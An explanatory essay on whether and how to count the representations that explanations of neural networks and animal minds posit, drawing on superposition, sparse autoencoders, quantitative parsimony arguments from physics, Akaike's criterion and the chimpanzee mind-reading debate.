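# Counting the Representations That Explanations of Neural Networks Posit

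## What parsimony, representation and superposition mean

In cognitive science and neural network research, a representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as a pattern of brain activity that stands for a face. Researchers often prefer explanations of behaviour that posit fewer representations. This preference is a form of parsimony, the principle that a theory should not assume more than it needs. To apply it, researchers have to count the representations in each explanation. This is hard for artificial neural networks because each representation is spread over many units, the representations overlap, and there may be more representations than units. Researchers disagree about what to count and whether there is a definite number.

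Research on food-storing birds offers a fairly simple case of two explanations that differ in this way. In a 1999 experiment, scrub jays hid peanuts and kibble in different places, then ate their fill of one food. Afterwards they searched mostly where they had hidden the other, even when the experimenters had secretly removed it. In *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) wrote out the protocols of 28 published experiments in a formal language so that they could run computer models of the birds through them.

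They compared two models that differ in how the bird decides where to store food next. In both, one part controls the bird's actions according to its hunger, and another links each food to the place where the bird hid it. The Planning-By-Replay Model also contains a list of time-tagged memories, each recording the features of a storage site, how hungry the bird was, and the result of its attempt to get the food back. Before storing more food, the simulated bird compares its present situation with the list. The Plastic Caching Model has no such list. Instead, a failed retrieval lowers the bird's preference for that site and a successful one raises it. Voudouris reports in *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (2026) that both models can explain the results of the 28 experiments.

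The missing list counts in favour of the Plastic Caching Model only if three conditions hold. The two models must do equally well in other respects, which they roughly do on these experiments. Having fewer representations must be a reason to think a model true, or at least a reason to work with it. And each model must have a definite number of representations. This last condition is easy to overlook with the birds, because the modellers wrote the list into the program and can look up its length. But the Plastic Caching Model stores preferences. If a stored preference for a site also represents something about that site, then this model has representations too, and someone has to count them before saying it has fewer.

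### Morgan's canon and the senses of simplicity

Psychologists have argued about such cases for more than a century. In 1894 the British polymath Conwy Lloyd Morgan published a rule, now called Morgan's canon, that forbids explaining an animal's action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a faculty "which stands lower in the psychological scale" could explain it. According to *Morgan's Canon* (Halina, 2026), writers had linked the rule to parsimony by the early 20th century, and this is still the dominant reading. The version of this reading that bears on counting representations treats the canon as a demand for ontological parsimony, which means preferring the hypothesis that explains the behaviour with the fewest cognitive processes.

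Other versions of the canon can lead to the opposite conclusion. On an evolutionary reading, the best hypothesis is the one that needs the fewest changes in the animal's ancestry. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, so a psychologist using this reading might credit them with human-like causal learning as well as associative learning (learning by forming links between events), which, as Halina points out, means more cognitive processes. On a hierarchical reading, associative learning is preferred to imagination or theory of mind simply because it ranks lower.

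Morgan himself did not think that simple explanations are more likely to be true. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, he considers the objection that crediting an animal with reason is often simpler than crediting it with a complicated set of learned responses. He grants this but replies that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He points out that a sudden rift in the earth's crust would explain the canyon of the Colorado more simply than long ages of wear by the river, but geologists do not accept that explanation. Morgan based his canon on evolution. An animal may be at a stage where the higher faculty has not yet evolved, so psychologists should not assume the animal has it without good reason. Philosophers have mostly thought this argument fatally flawed, though *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025)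 defends it.

Morgan also added that the canon does not rule out higher processes if there is independent evidence that the animal has them. This seems important for neural networks, because researchers can look inside them and change their parts, and may find such evidence. The number of representations an explanation posits is then only one consideration among others.

"Simple" has many more meanings than these. Voudouris collects nine from the literature on animal minds:

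| Sense of simplicity | A hypothesis is simpler if it appeals to processes that... |
|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | are more like those behind human behaviour |
| Ubiquity | are more common across the animal kingdom |
| Recency | evolved less recently |
| Biological process | use less energy |
| Computational | compute more efficiently |
| Cladistic | already existed in an ancestral species |
| Ontological | involve fewer distinct sub-processes |
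| Representational | involve simpler mental representations |
| Minimal experience | need less learning to produce the behaviour |

People who count representations are judging ontological simplicity, but the parts they count are representations instead of sub-processes. Ontological simplicity is easy to confuse with representational simplicity, which concerns how complicated each representation is. Suppose that on one hypothesis a chimpanzee has a single thought about what a rival knows, and on another it represents a dozen separate facts about where the rival has looked. The first hypothesis posits fewer representations, but it is less simple in the representational sense because its one representation is of what is in another mind. Evolutionary age is a third, separate matter, because an old process can have many parts.

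The nine senses contradict one another in places. Voudouris also finds little reason to believe that being simpler in any of these senses makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. Voudouris would therefore still use simplicity to help think up new hypotheses, but not to choose between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which concerns the number and complexity of a theory's principles, from parsimony, which concerns the things the theory posits. The two can conflict. Astronomers who posited the planet Neptune added an object, but could then explain the orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Qualitative parsimony means positing fewer kinds of thing, and quantitative parsimony means positing fewer individual things. Most of the philosophical literature is about kinds. Counting representations is mainly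 a quantitative matter, because two explanations of the same network may posit the same kind of thing, one of them 4,000 times and the other 16,000 times.

Two theories are easiest to compare for parsimony when one posits everything the other does and something more. Such cases are rare, and the bird models are not among them, since one posits a list of memories and the other posits adjustable preferences. Parsimony also decides between two explanations only if other things are equal. Some people explain the behaviour of a language model, which is a neural network trained on text, by how its training produced it, and then say that mental states are superfluous. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) grants that this explanation may posit less, but explanations of this sort may also be much less informative.

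### What a representation is

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, starts from a broad idea of a representation as a state inside an agent that stands in for something. That something can be a part of the environment, another internal state, or a thing that does not exist, such as a unicorn. The review then sorts researchers' uses of the word into three levels, according to how much each use requires of the state.

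At the least demanding level, a state only has to carry information, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At the middle level, the information must be usable, which means that it bears on the system's goals and is in a format that later stages could read. The output of the retina carries information about which object is in view but falls short of this level, because the brain has to process it further before that information is easy to access. At the most demanding level, the system must actually use the state, so that the state causally affects what happens downstream. A state can meet the middle level but not this one if it carries usable information that no other part of the system ever reads.

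This choice makes a large difference to any count. If carrying information is enough, then any non-constant function of the input represents the input, and a single state can represent many things. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges. By the information standard, it simultaneously represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture. The strict standard is more sensible for counting what an explanation posits. By that standard, a representation is an internal state that stands for something and that the system uses because it stands for that thing.

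Machine-learning researchers usually mean less than this. They call almost any internal encoding of the input a representation, which works well for engineering. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) uses a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why this is not enough for stronger claims. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, but a horse in poor light can also cause it. Correlation alone does not settle whether the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse, or represents something like dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and makes no error. One popular response looks at the state's function, including how later parts of the system use it. If they use it to respond to dogs, that is a reason to say it represents dogs.

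Philosophers also distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or mathematical state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. In the printed word "cat", the vehicle is the ink and the content is cats. If the word appears twice on a page, there are two vehicles but one content, so counting vehicles gives a different total from counting contents.

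It is not obvious what the vehicles in a neural network are, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points to philosophical work on this question going back to 1993. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers one answer. In its approach, researchers start with a simple causal model of the computation, find the structure in the network that plays the same causal role as a variable in that model, and assign the variable's content to that structure. Vehicles found this way are generally not single neurons, or even sets of neurons.

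### Activation vectors, features and superposition

An artificial neural network consists of many units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero (a rule called ReLU). Training means adjusting the weights until the network's outputs are good. For a given input, each unit in a layer produces one number, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, the 1,000 numbers from a layer of 1,000 units fix a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

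Representations are harder to count because many units respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such units polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea that a network might work this way to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others on distributed representations. A distributed representation is a pattern over many units, each of which also helps to carry other representations.

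Spreading representations over units does not by itself change how many there are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with two units and two properties of the input. Suppose the properties are "mentions a dog" and "is written in French", and each starts with its own unit, so the dog property has the activation vector (1, 0) and the French property has (0, 1). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives about (0.7, 0.7) and (−0.7, 0.7), and each unit now responds to both properties. But the two directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back recovers the original arrangement, so no information is lost and there are still two representations.

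Researchers therefore tend to look at directions in the space of activation vectors instead of at single units. They use the word feature for a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, and they often take each feature to correspond to one direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that an activation vector is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a component of a language model's activation vectors that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened this component, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Some features fit the hypothesis less well because they seem to need several dimensions or to lie along curves. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as an approximation that holds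 in some settings.

A plane has room for two directions at right angles to each other, and a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for 1,000. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, in which a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the others. Interference matters less if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one input. For example, most sentences do not mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so a feature for the bridge seldom interferes with other features. Shi and colleagues count overlapping directions as superposition only if a decoder, a procedure for reading the features back, can recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

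If superposition is common, the number of units in a layer does not simply limit the number of features. Small artificial networks do learn to store features in superposition, but in large language models it is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic units do not prove it, because they can also arise in networks with enough units for every feature to have its own, as Barez and colleagues note.

### Three directions in a plane

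To study features that may be in superposition, researchers describe activation vectors with a dictionary, a set of directions that they add together in different amounts. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more directions than the space has dimensions. A very small example shows what goes wrong with an overcomplete dictionary and how to repair it. Take three arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

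w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

These arrows cancel out, so w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0. Now take the point h = 2w₁ + w₂, which is about (1.5, 0.87) in ordinary coordinates. Because the three arrows sum to zero, adding the same number t to all three weights leaves the point where it is:

h = (2 + t)w₁ + (1 + t)w₂ + t w₃, for every number t

With t = 0 the weights are 2, 1 and 0. With t = 1 they are 3, 2 and 1, and with t = −1 they are 1, 0 and −1. Each value of t gives a different set of weights, so there are infinitely many sets for h, and the same is true for every other point in the plane. Someone who knows only h and the three arrows cannot work out how strongly each feature was present, or even how many were present.

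We now add the rules that no weight may be negative and at most two may be nonzero. The third weight is t, so t cannot be negative. If t is positive, all three weights are positive, which breaks the second rule. So t must be 0, and the weights are 2, 1 and 0. The same reasoning works for any point. We can take any set of weights that gives the point and subtract the smallest weight from all three. The smallest becomes zero and the others end up at zero or above. No other shift has this result.

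Both rules are necessary. If negative weights are not allowed but all three weights may be positive, every t from zero upwards still works. If negative weights are allowed but at most two weights may differ from zero, three answers remain: (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2). The rules can also change the number of directions needed. The point w₁ + w₂ equals −w₃, so reaching it takes two directions if negative weights are not allowed and only one if they are.

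An overcomplete dictionary gives a definite answer only with an added assumption, in this case that the weights are sparse and non-negative. That assumption might be false of the network. If all three features were present with strengths 3, 2 and 1, the two rules would still return 2, 1 and 0, and we would count two features instead of three. If all three were present at equal strength, the activation vector would be zero, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could then tell this input from one with no features.

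The choice of dictionary is a further assumption. Two arrows at right angles can also describe every point in the plane, each in exactly one way and with no rule about sparsity. One reason to use three arrows instead would be that nearly all the activation vectors lie along w₁, w₂ or w₃. The dictionary of three then describes each of those vectors with a single weight. A pair of arrows at right angles can line up with at most one of the three, and it needs two weights for vectors along the others. The dictionary of three therefore contains more directions but uses fewer of them per input on average. Someone who wants the explanation with fewer representations has to decide whether to count the directions in the dictionary or the directions used for each input.

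Real layers have thousands of dimensions and nobody knows the directions in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few members of a large dictionary. One half, the encoder, turns an activation vector into a long list of weights, most of them zero. The other half, the decoder, multiplies each direction in the dictionary by its weight and adds up the results. Each item in the dictionary is a latent. In the standard design, training tries to make the following quantity small:

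(squared error of the rebuilt vector) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Penalising the number of non-zero weights would be more direct, but that number changes only in jumps, so it gives no useful signal to a training method that works by small adjustments. Many SAEs also apply ReLU to the weights, which rules out negative ones, as in the example with three arrows.

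An SAE's active count, also written L0, is the number of latents that are non-zero on one input. Its dictionary size is the total number of latents. Researchers choose the dictionary size before training, usually as a whole-number multiple of the layer's dimensions, so a layer with 1,000 dimensions and a multiple of 16 gives 16,000 latents. A latent does not necessarily match a feature of the network. Different sets of directions can sometimes reconstruct the same activation vectors, so accurate reconstruction is not enough to show that the SAE has found the directions the network uses.

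## Checking whether a smaller count would be evidence

Suppose two researchers explain the same behaviour of a network, one with 4,000 representations and the other with 16,000, and their explanations are otherwise equally good. Philosophers disagree about whether the smaller number is any reason to believe the first researcher. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis wrote that a good hypothesis posits few kinds of thing, but that he recognised "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". This suited Lewis's theory that other possible worlds are as real as ours. *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* (Huemer 2009) explains that Lewis thought these worlds are the same kind of thing as the actual world, so believing in them adds no new kind. By the same reasoning, the extra 12,000 representations would not count against the second explanation, because both researchers believe in representations.

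Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, replies with an episode from physics. In the 1920s and 1930s, beta decay puzzled physicists. An atomic nucleus emits an electron in this process, but it loses more energy than the electron carries away. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried off the rest, and Enrico Fermi worked out the theory and named the particle the neutrino. Both usually wrote as if each decay produced exactly one. But two neutrinos, or seventeen million, sharing the missing energy equally would have explained the measurements just as well. Nolan thinks that Pauli and Fermi would have dismissed the theory with seventeen million neutrinos, and would have been right to. If numbers did not matter, they should have had no opinion about how many neutrinos each decay produced.

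Nolan shows that in the theory with seventeen million neutrinos, each one carries a little of the missing energy, and the total would be wrong without it. The explanation could likewise use all 16,000 representations. If it does, a critic cannot dismiss 12,000 of them as contributing nothing.

Nolan also argues that we should count the things of each kind separately. Someone who believes that numbers and sets exist already believes in infinitely many things, so seventeen million neutrinos would not make the total any larger, but positing them would still make a theory of beta decay worse. Nolan leaves it to others to explain why positing fewer things of a kind should be good.

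### The missing half unit of spin

The philosopher Alan Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, tries to answer it. Baker looks at another quantity that went missing in beta decay, called spin. Physicists assumed that the total spin stays the same in any decay, but after beta decay the particles they could detect had 1/2 too little. Many hypotheses would explain this:

- H₁: each decay emits 1 neutrino with spin 1/2.
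- H₂: each decay emits 2 neutrinos with spin 1/4 each.
- H₁₀: each decay emits 10 neutrinos with spin 1/20 each.
- Hₙ: each decay emits n neutrinos with spin 1/(2n) each.

Since n × 1/(2n) = 1/2, these hypotheses all account for the missing spin equally well. But Baker points out that they do not do equally well with other experiments. Physicists in the 1930s studied many kinds of decay and never found 1/20 or 9/20 of a unit of spin missing. Someone who accepts H₁ can easily explain this by saying that no particles with a spin of 1/20 exist. Someone who accepts H₁₀ cannot say this, and has to explain why neutrinos never turn up singly or in groups of nine. They could add a law that neutrinos always come in tens, but then their theory has an extra law, and we can ask why it holds.

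So for Baker, the smaller number is valuable only because it lets physicists explain more. The preference for it should therefore disappear when it does not help, and Baker gives two such cases. Neutrinos can have any amount of energy, so one neutrino explains the missing energy no better than ten do. If only energy had gone missing, there might have been no reason to prefer one neutrino. Or suppose physicists had already accepted two undetected particles, one with spin 1/2 and one with spin 1/20. Whichever particle they chose for beta decay, they would have to explain why they never see a spin of 1/20 go missing, and Baker thinks we would have little or no preference for the single particle.

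Baker applies the argument only to what he calls additive cases, in which the things posited are alike in the relevant respects and each adds to a total that we want to explain. Unseen planets that disturb the orbit of a known planet are not an additive case, because planets differ in mass and their pulls can cancel out. Baker still thinks that astronomers should prefer positing one unseen planet to positing 107, but for a different reason.

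### The cost of extra assumptions

Jansson and Tallant's *Quantitative Parsimony: Probably for the Better* gives a reason that also covers the planets. Let E be the evidence from beta decay, including the fact that nobody has observed a spin-1/4 neutrino on its own. Given the background physics, E follows from H₁ but not from H₂, because if there were two neutrinos we would expect to be able to observe one of them alone. So if H₁ and H₂ were equally probable before the evidence, H₁ is more probable after it.

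A defender of H₂ can repair it by adding a law, L, that these neutrinos only appear in pairs. E then follows from H₂ and L together, but the repair has a price:

Pr(H₂ and L) = Pr(H₂) × Pr(L given H₂)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that H₁ and H₂ each start with a probability of 0.3, and that L has a probability of 0.2 if H₂ is true. The repaired hypothesis then starts at 0.06, a fifth of the probability of H₁. If physicists instead had strong independent reasons to believe L, so that its probability was 0.95, the repaired hypothesis would start at 0.285 and H₁ would have almost no advantage.

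Jansson and Tallant apply the same reasoning to chemistry. In the early nineteenth century, chemists knew that two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen make two volumes of steam. Amedeo Avogadro explained this by supposing that each molecule of hydrogen or oxygen contains two atoms, although four would also have explained it. Assume that water contains two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom. With two atoms per molecule, the gases could make two volumes of H₂O or one of H₄O₂. With four, they could make four volumes of H₂O, two of H₄O₂ or one of H₈O₄. If the possibilities in each case are equally probable, the two volumes that chemists observed had a probability of 1/2 on Avogadro's hypothesis and only 1/3 on the four-atom hypothesis. As for the planets, astronomers could explain the disturbed orbit of Uranus by one unseen planet, while two would have needed masses and orbits that happened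 to imitate the effect of one.

The argument compares only explanations of the same fact against the same background knowledge. Without this limit, it would absurdly give us a reason to think the universe will end soon, because an earlier end means fewer beta decays and so fewer neutrinos. The argument also does not show that one neutrino is more probable than two or more, because the probabilities of the rival hypotheses might add up to more than that of H₁.

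### Whether representations are like neutrinos

Representations are not an additive case in Baker's sense, and are closer to planets in three respects. The directions in a dictionary do add up to an activation vector, but they are not alike, since one might stand for dogs and another for French. They can also be present to different degrees on different inputs, which makes them more like the neutrino's energy than its spin. And they can cancel out, as the three arrows in the plane do when all are equally present.

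Jansson and Tallant's argument could still apply. Suppose that all the activation vectors from a layer lie along a single line. One researcher posits one feature in that direction. Another posits two features at right angles, and has to add that they always rise and fall in the same proportion. The explanation with one feature is more probable unless there is some reason for the two to vary together, as in the case of two planets that together have the same effects as one.

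But the same argument can also favour the larger number. In the earlier example with three arrows 120 degrees apart, nearly every activation vector lay along one of the arrows. Suppose a researcher describes these vectors with two features, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A vector along w₂ then contains −0.5 of the first feature and 0.87 of the second, and a vector along w₃ contains −0.5 and −0.87. The researcher has to add that whenever the second feature is present, the first is present in a negative amount about 0.58 times as large. Someone who posits three features has to assume that they seldom occur together, which may well be easier to believe. If so, the three-feature explanation is more probable, because the argument counts against unexplained coincidence, and positing fewer features does not always avoid that.

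### Likelihood

In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), the philosopher Elliott Sober summarises three ways in which parsimony can matter to what we should believe: likelihood, predictive accuracy and prior probability.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Evidence favours the hypothesis with the higher likelihood. Sober's main example is the choice between one common cause and several separate causes. If two students hand in identical essays, it is usually more likely that they copied from one source than that each wrote the same words independently. But Sober stresses that this depends on empirical assumptions, and under different ones the separate causes have the higher likelihood.

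The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a case from child development where the evidence goes against a single cause. At around 18 months, children start to sort objects into categories and ask for the names of everything. At about the same age, they begin to pass tests with hidden objects and to use the word "gone". The changes within each pair are correlated, but the two pairs are not correlated with each other. So each pair probably has its own cause, rather than all four changes coming from a general increase in intelligence.

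Huemer gives a more general reason why a simpler theory might have a higher likelihood: it often allows fewer outcomes. Suppose a simple theory allows two equally probable outcomes, and a complex theory allows those two and two others, all equally probable. If one of the shared outcomes happens, its probability was 1/2 on the simple theory and 1/4 on the complex one. An astronomer who explains the orbit of Uranus by one new planet can adjust at least two things, the new planet's mass and orbit. With 83 new planets, the astronomer could adjust at least 166 things and fit almost any observation.

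This only works when positing more things gives the theory more freedom. Baker's neutrinos add no freedom, because all ten in H₁₀ have the same fixed spin. A theory can also gain freedom without positing more things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an elliptical orbit has more adjustable numbers than a circular one, but replacing circles with ellipses adds no planets.

### Predictive accuracy

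The adjustable numbers in a model are called its parameters, and the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to weigh them against how well the model fits the data. Akaike was not asking whether a model is true. He wanted to know how well it will predict new data after we have fitted it to old data. A model with many parameters can fit accidents in the old data that will not happen again. Akaike proved that, under fairly general assumptions, this formula gives an unbiased estimate of a model's predictive accuracy:

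log Pr(data given L(M)) − k

Here M is the model, L(M) is M with the parameter values that best fit the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. Statisticians call this score the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), and in this form a higher score is better.

Sober's *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* explains the idea with an invented study of lung cancer in four groups of 1,000 people. There are 50 cases among smokers exposed to asbestos, 30 among other smokers, 20 among non-smokers exposed to asbestos, and 3 among people with neither exposure. The models can use up to four parameters: a baseline risk, an added risk from smoking, an added risk from asbestos, and an extra risk from having both exposures. The model with all four fits the data perfectly. The table shows how far each model's natural log-likelihood falls below that model's. Adding k, the number of parameters, to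 this loss ranks the models in the same order as Akaike's formula, except that here the lowest number is best.

| Model | Parameters (k) | Fit lost | Fit lost + k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure matters | 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Only asbestos matters | 2 | 19.9 | 21.9 |
| Only smoking matters | 2 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Both matter and their risks add up | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Both matter and they interact | 4 | 0 | 4 |

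The model in which the risks add up does best. The last model fits slightly better, but not by enough to justify a fourth parameter. The two models at the bottom posit the same causes, smoking and asbestos, and differ only in the number of parameters. So k is not a count of the things a model posits, and we cannot just replace it with a count of representations.

A good score is also not a reason to think a model is true. Sober notes that a model everyone knows to be false can be expected to predict better than a true one if the true one has too many parameters to estimate well from the data. Statisticians also disagree about how heavily to penalize each parameter. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion, a common alternative, the penalty per parameter increases as the sample grows. *Sober as a Judge* (2016) questions whether the good behaviour of Akaike's criterion on large samples is enough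 to show that parsimony matters to what we should believe.

### Prior probability

Sober is skeptical that simpler theories are more probable before we have any evidence, except in one special case. The theory that A and B are both true cannot be more probable than the theory that A is true, whatever the evidence. So if we have evidence for A and none for B, we can assert A and say nothing about B. Sober calls this the razor of silence. Under the razor of denial, we would also assert that B is false. That needs its own justification, because "A and not B" is not automatically more probable than "A and B".

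The difference is easy to miss when the theories are about numbers. The probability that a basket holds at least two apples cannot be higher than the probability that it holds at least one. But it may well be more likely to hold exactly two than exactly one, for instance if someone always packs apples in pairs. Similarly, a network cannot be more likely to have at least 16,000 representations than at least 4,000. That does not make it more likely to have exactly 4,000 than exactly 16,000, which is roughly what researchers who prefer the smaller count usually want to claim.

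Huemer discusses one attempt to show by mathematics alone that a smaller count is more probable. A theory cannot posit fewer than zero things, but there is no upper limit. The probabilities of all the possible numbers must add up to 1, so they must approach zero as the numbers get larger. But they do not have to fall at every step, and could rise to a peak at 16,000 before falling.

### Counting representations in chimpanzees

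Psychologists have tried to use a count of representations in the debate about whether chimpanzees form beliefs about what others see, know or want (mind-reading), or predict what others will do from what they can observe, with no idea that others have minds (behaviour-reading).

In *The Primate Mindreading Controversy*, Fitzpatrick describes the best-known experiments, which Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published with colleagues in 2000 and 2001. The experiments relied on the fact that a dominant chimpanzee will take any food it can and punish a subordinate who competes for it. The experimenters put one of each in cages on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but only the subordinate could see the other, which was behind a barrier. The experimenters then released them both, giving the subordinate a small head start. The subordinates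 preferred the food behind the barrier.

To test whether the subordinates were only reacting to where the dominant went, the experimenters sometimes kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen. The subordinates still preferred the hidden food. A liking for food near barriers would not explain this either, because they had no preference when the barrier was transparent. In the 2001 experiments there was one piece of food, and the experimenters varied whether the dominant watched them hide it. Subordinates went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen it hidden, and also when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with another that had not.

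Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that none of this is evidence for mind-reading. A chimpanzee cannot see another's mental state, so to work out that the dominant knows where the food is, it first has to notice something observable, such as the dominant being present and facing the food. But then it could use a rule like "a dominant that faced the food will go after it" and leave out the step about knowledge. A mind-reader needs all the representations of behaviour that a behaviour-reader has, and representations of mental states as well. So they think that positing mind-reading does not make the explanation more economical.

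Tomasello and Call count differently. They accept that some rule about behaviour could explain each experiment, but "the postulated rule must be different in each case". One rule would be about opaque barriers, another about transparent ones, and another about who was in the room when the food arrived. If chimpanzees understand seeing, a single idea covers all the experiments.

Suppose there are five such experiments. Tomasello and Call see a choice between five rules and one concept. Povinelli and Vonk see a choice between five representations of behaviour and those five plus at least one more. Both sides are comparing the same two hypotheses, and each thinks its own has the smaller number. According to Fitzpatrick, this is because they are counting different things. Tomasello and Call care about how unified the explanation is, while Povinelli and Vonk care about how much the animal has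 to represent.

Fitzpatrick thinks that Tomasello and Call have the better argument, but not because one is less than five. The chimpanzees would have had to acquire each rule, and they had probably had little chance to learn how others behave around transparent barriers. An animal that understood seeing could work out what to do the first time. If this is right, a long list of rules is a problem only because it is hard to explain how the animal acquired them. A chimpanzee that had grown up among transparent barriers could have just as many rules without this problem.

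### Chains and forks

Sober suggests a way to get evidence on the question without deciding which count is the right one. The first step is to draw the hypotheses as causal models. Three of them are chains:

1. stimulus → belief about behaviour → belief about a mind → response
2. stimulus → belief about behaviour → response
3. stimulus → response

If psychologists only record how often a stimulus leads to a response, they cannot tell these apart. Any frequency that fits one chain will fit the others. They might prefer a shorter chain because it is simpler, but the data give them no help. It is different when there are two responses:

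4. stimulus → one internal state → response 1 and response 2
5. stimulus → response 1, and separately stimulus → response 2

These are forks. In model 5, the stimulus screens off each response from the other. This means that once we know the stimulus, finding out that the animal made response 1 tells us nothing more about whether it will make response 2. In symbols, with S for the stimulus and R₁ and R₂ for the responses:

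Pr(R₂ given S and R₁) = Pr(R₂ given S)

In model 4 this is generally false. Suppose the stimulus produces the internal state half the time, and each response has a probability of 0.9 when the state is present and 0.1 when it is absent. Each response then happens half the time overall. But an animal that makes response 1 is probably in the internal state, so the probability that it also makes response 2 rises to 0.82. In model 5 it would stay at 0.5. A psychologist who looked at each response separately would see 0.5 in both models and could not tell them apart.

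Sober builds a test from two experiments that Melis, Call and Tomasello published in 2006. In one, chimpanzees could steal food from a person by reaching through a clear tunnel or an opaque one, and they mostly chose the opaque one. In the other, they could use a noisy trapdoor or a silent one, and they mostly chose the silent one. Sober proposes giving the same animals both tasks close together. If a chimpanzee thinks about what the person will notice, that thought should affect both choices, so animals that choose the opaque tunnel should be more likely to choose the silent trapdoor. If a chimpanzee instead has one rule about tunnels and an unrelated rule about noise, the two choices should not be linked once we take the stimuli into account.

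Model 4 has an internal state that model 5 lacks. In this test, a strong enough correlation would be a reason to accept that state, even though model 5 is simpler.

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objects that the test might not separate mind-readers from behaviour-readers. Andrews suggests that a behaviour-reader could also have a general concept, such as "detection" in the sense that litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. A chimpanzee might have learned that it gets food when others do not detect it, whether because it hid behind a rock or kept quiet. It would then choose both the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor, and its choices would be correlated just like a mind-reader's. Both kinds of animal would have learned from the same experiences, so Andrews also sees no reason to attribute a longer list of learned rules to the behaviour-reader.

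Povinelli and Vonk proposed a different test. A chimpanzee first learns, by trying on two buckets, that it can see with the blue one over its head but not with the red one. It then meets two people, one wearing each bucket. Before this, it has never seen anyone else wear them. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it seems to be using its own experience to work out what that person can see. Andrews reports that chimpanzees and ravens have since passed versions of this test. But she thinks a chimpanzee could pass without thinking about seeing, by learning that it cannot do things while wearing the red bucket.

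Andrews concludes that the two hypotheses may posit the same number of representations. Under both, the chimpanzee has some internal state that groups many situations together, but the hypotheses differ in what that state represents. In the terms of the last section, the vehicles could be the same and only the content different, so a count of vehicles would give the same number for both.

Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, agrees that Sober has not answered Povinelli and Vonk, but thinks Akaike's idea can still help if applied to the chimpanzee's own model. Like a scientist, a chimpanzee that predicts what others will do has to learn from past cases and apply what it learned to new ones. If it adjusts a separate rule for every situation, it may overfit, and a model with fewer parameters could predict better. Clatterbuck argues that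 mind-reading would give an animal this advantage. On this view, parsimony matters because it is useful to the chimpanzee, not because psychologists should prefer simple theories.

### What a useful count needs

A smaller number of representations can be evidence for an explanation only under certain conditions. The neutrino case meets all of them, but they are each hard to meet in the chimpanzee debate.

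Comparing two counts requires an agreed unit. Tomasello and Call count rules and concepts, while Povinelli and Vonk count everything the animal has to represent. Physicists who disagreed about the number of neutrinos would at least have been counting the same sort of thing. Sober found a similar problem in the debate about selfishness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The theory that all human action is selfish posits fewer ultimate desires than its rival but more beliefs about what will benefit oneself, so which theory is simpler depends on whether we count desires or beliefs.

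People who agree to count rules can still disagree about how many there are. "Others will not take food behind a rock" and "others will not take food behind a wall" could be two rules, or one rule about opaque objects. If nothing about the animal determines which, the number depends on how the psychologist writes the rules down.

There has to be a reason why a lower number is better. With the neutrino, the reason was that a larger number needs an extra law. Such a reason has to make the explanation more probable or better at predicting, and it has to apply to the case at hand, so parsimony's success with neutrinos is not enough.

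Akaike's argument does not directly supply that reason for neural networks. The number of parameters that we adjust to fit the data is k, and in a trained network those parameters are the weights. A network with a billion weights has the same billion weights, and makes the same predictions, whether a researcher explains it by positing 4,000 representations or 16,000.

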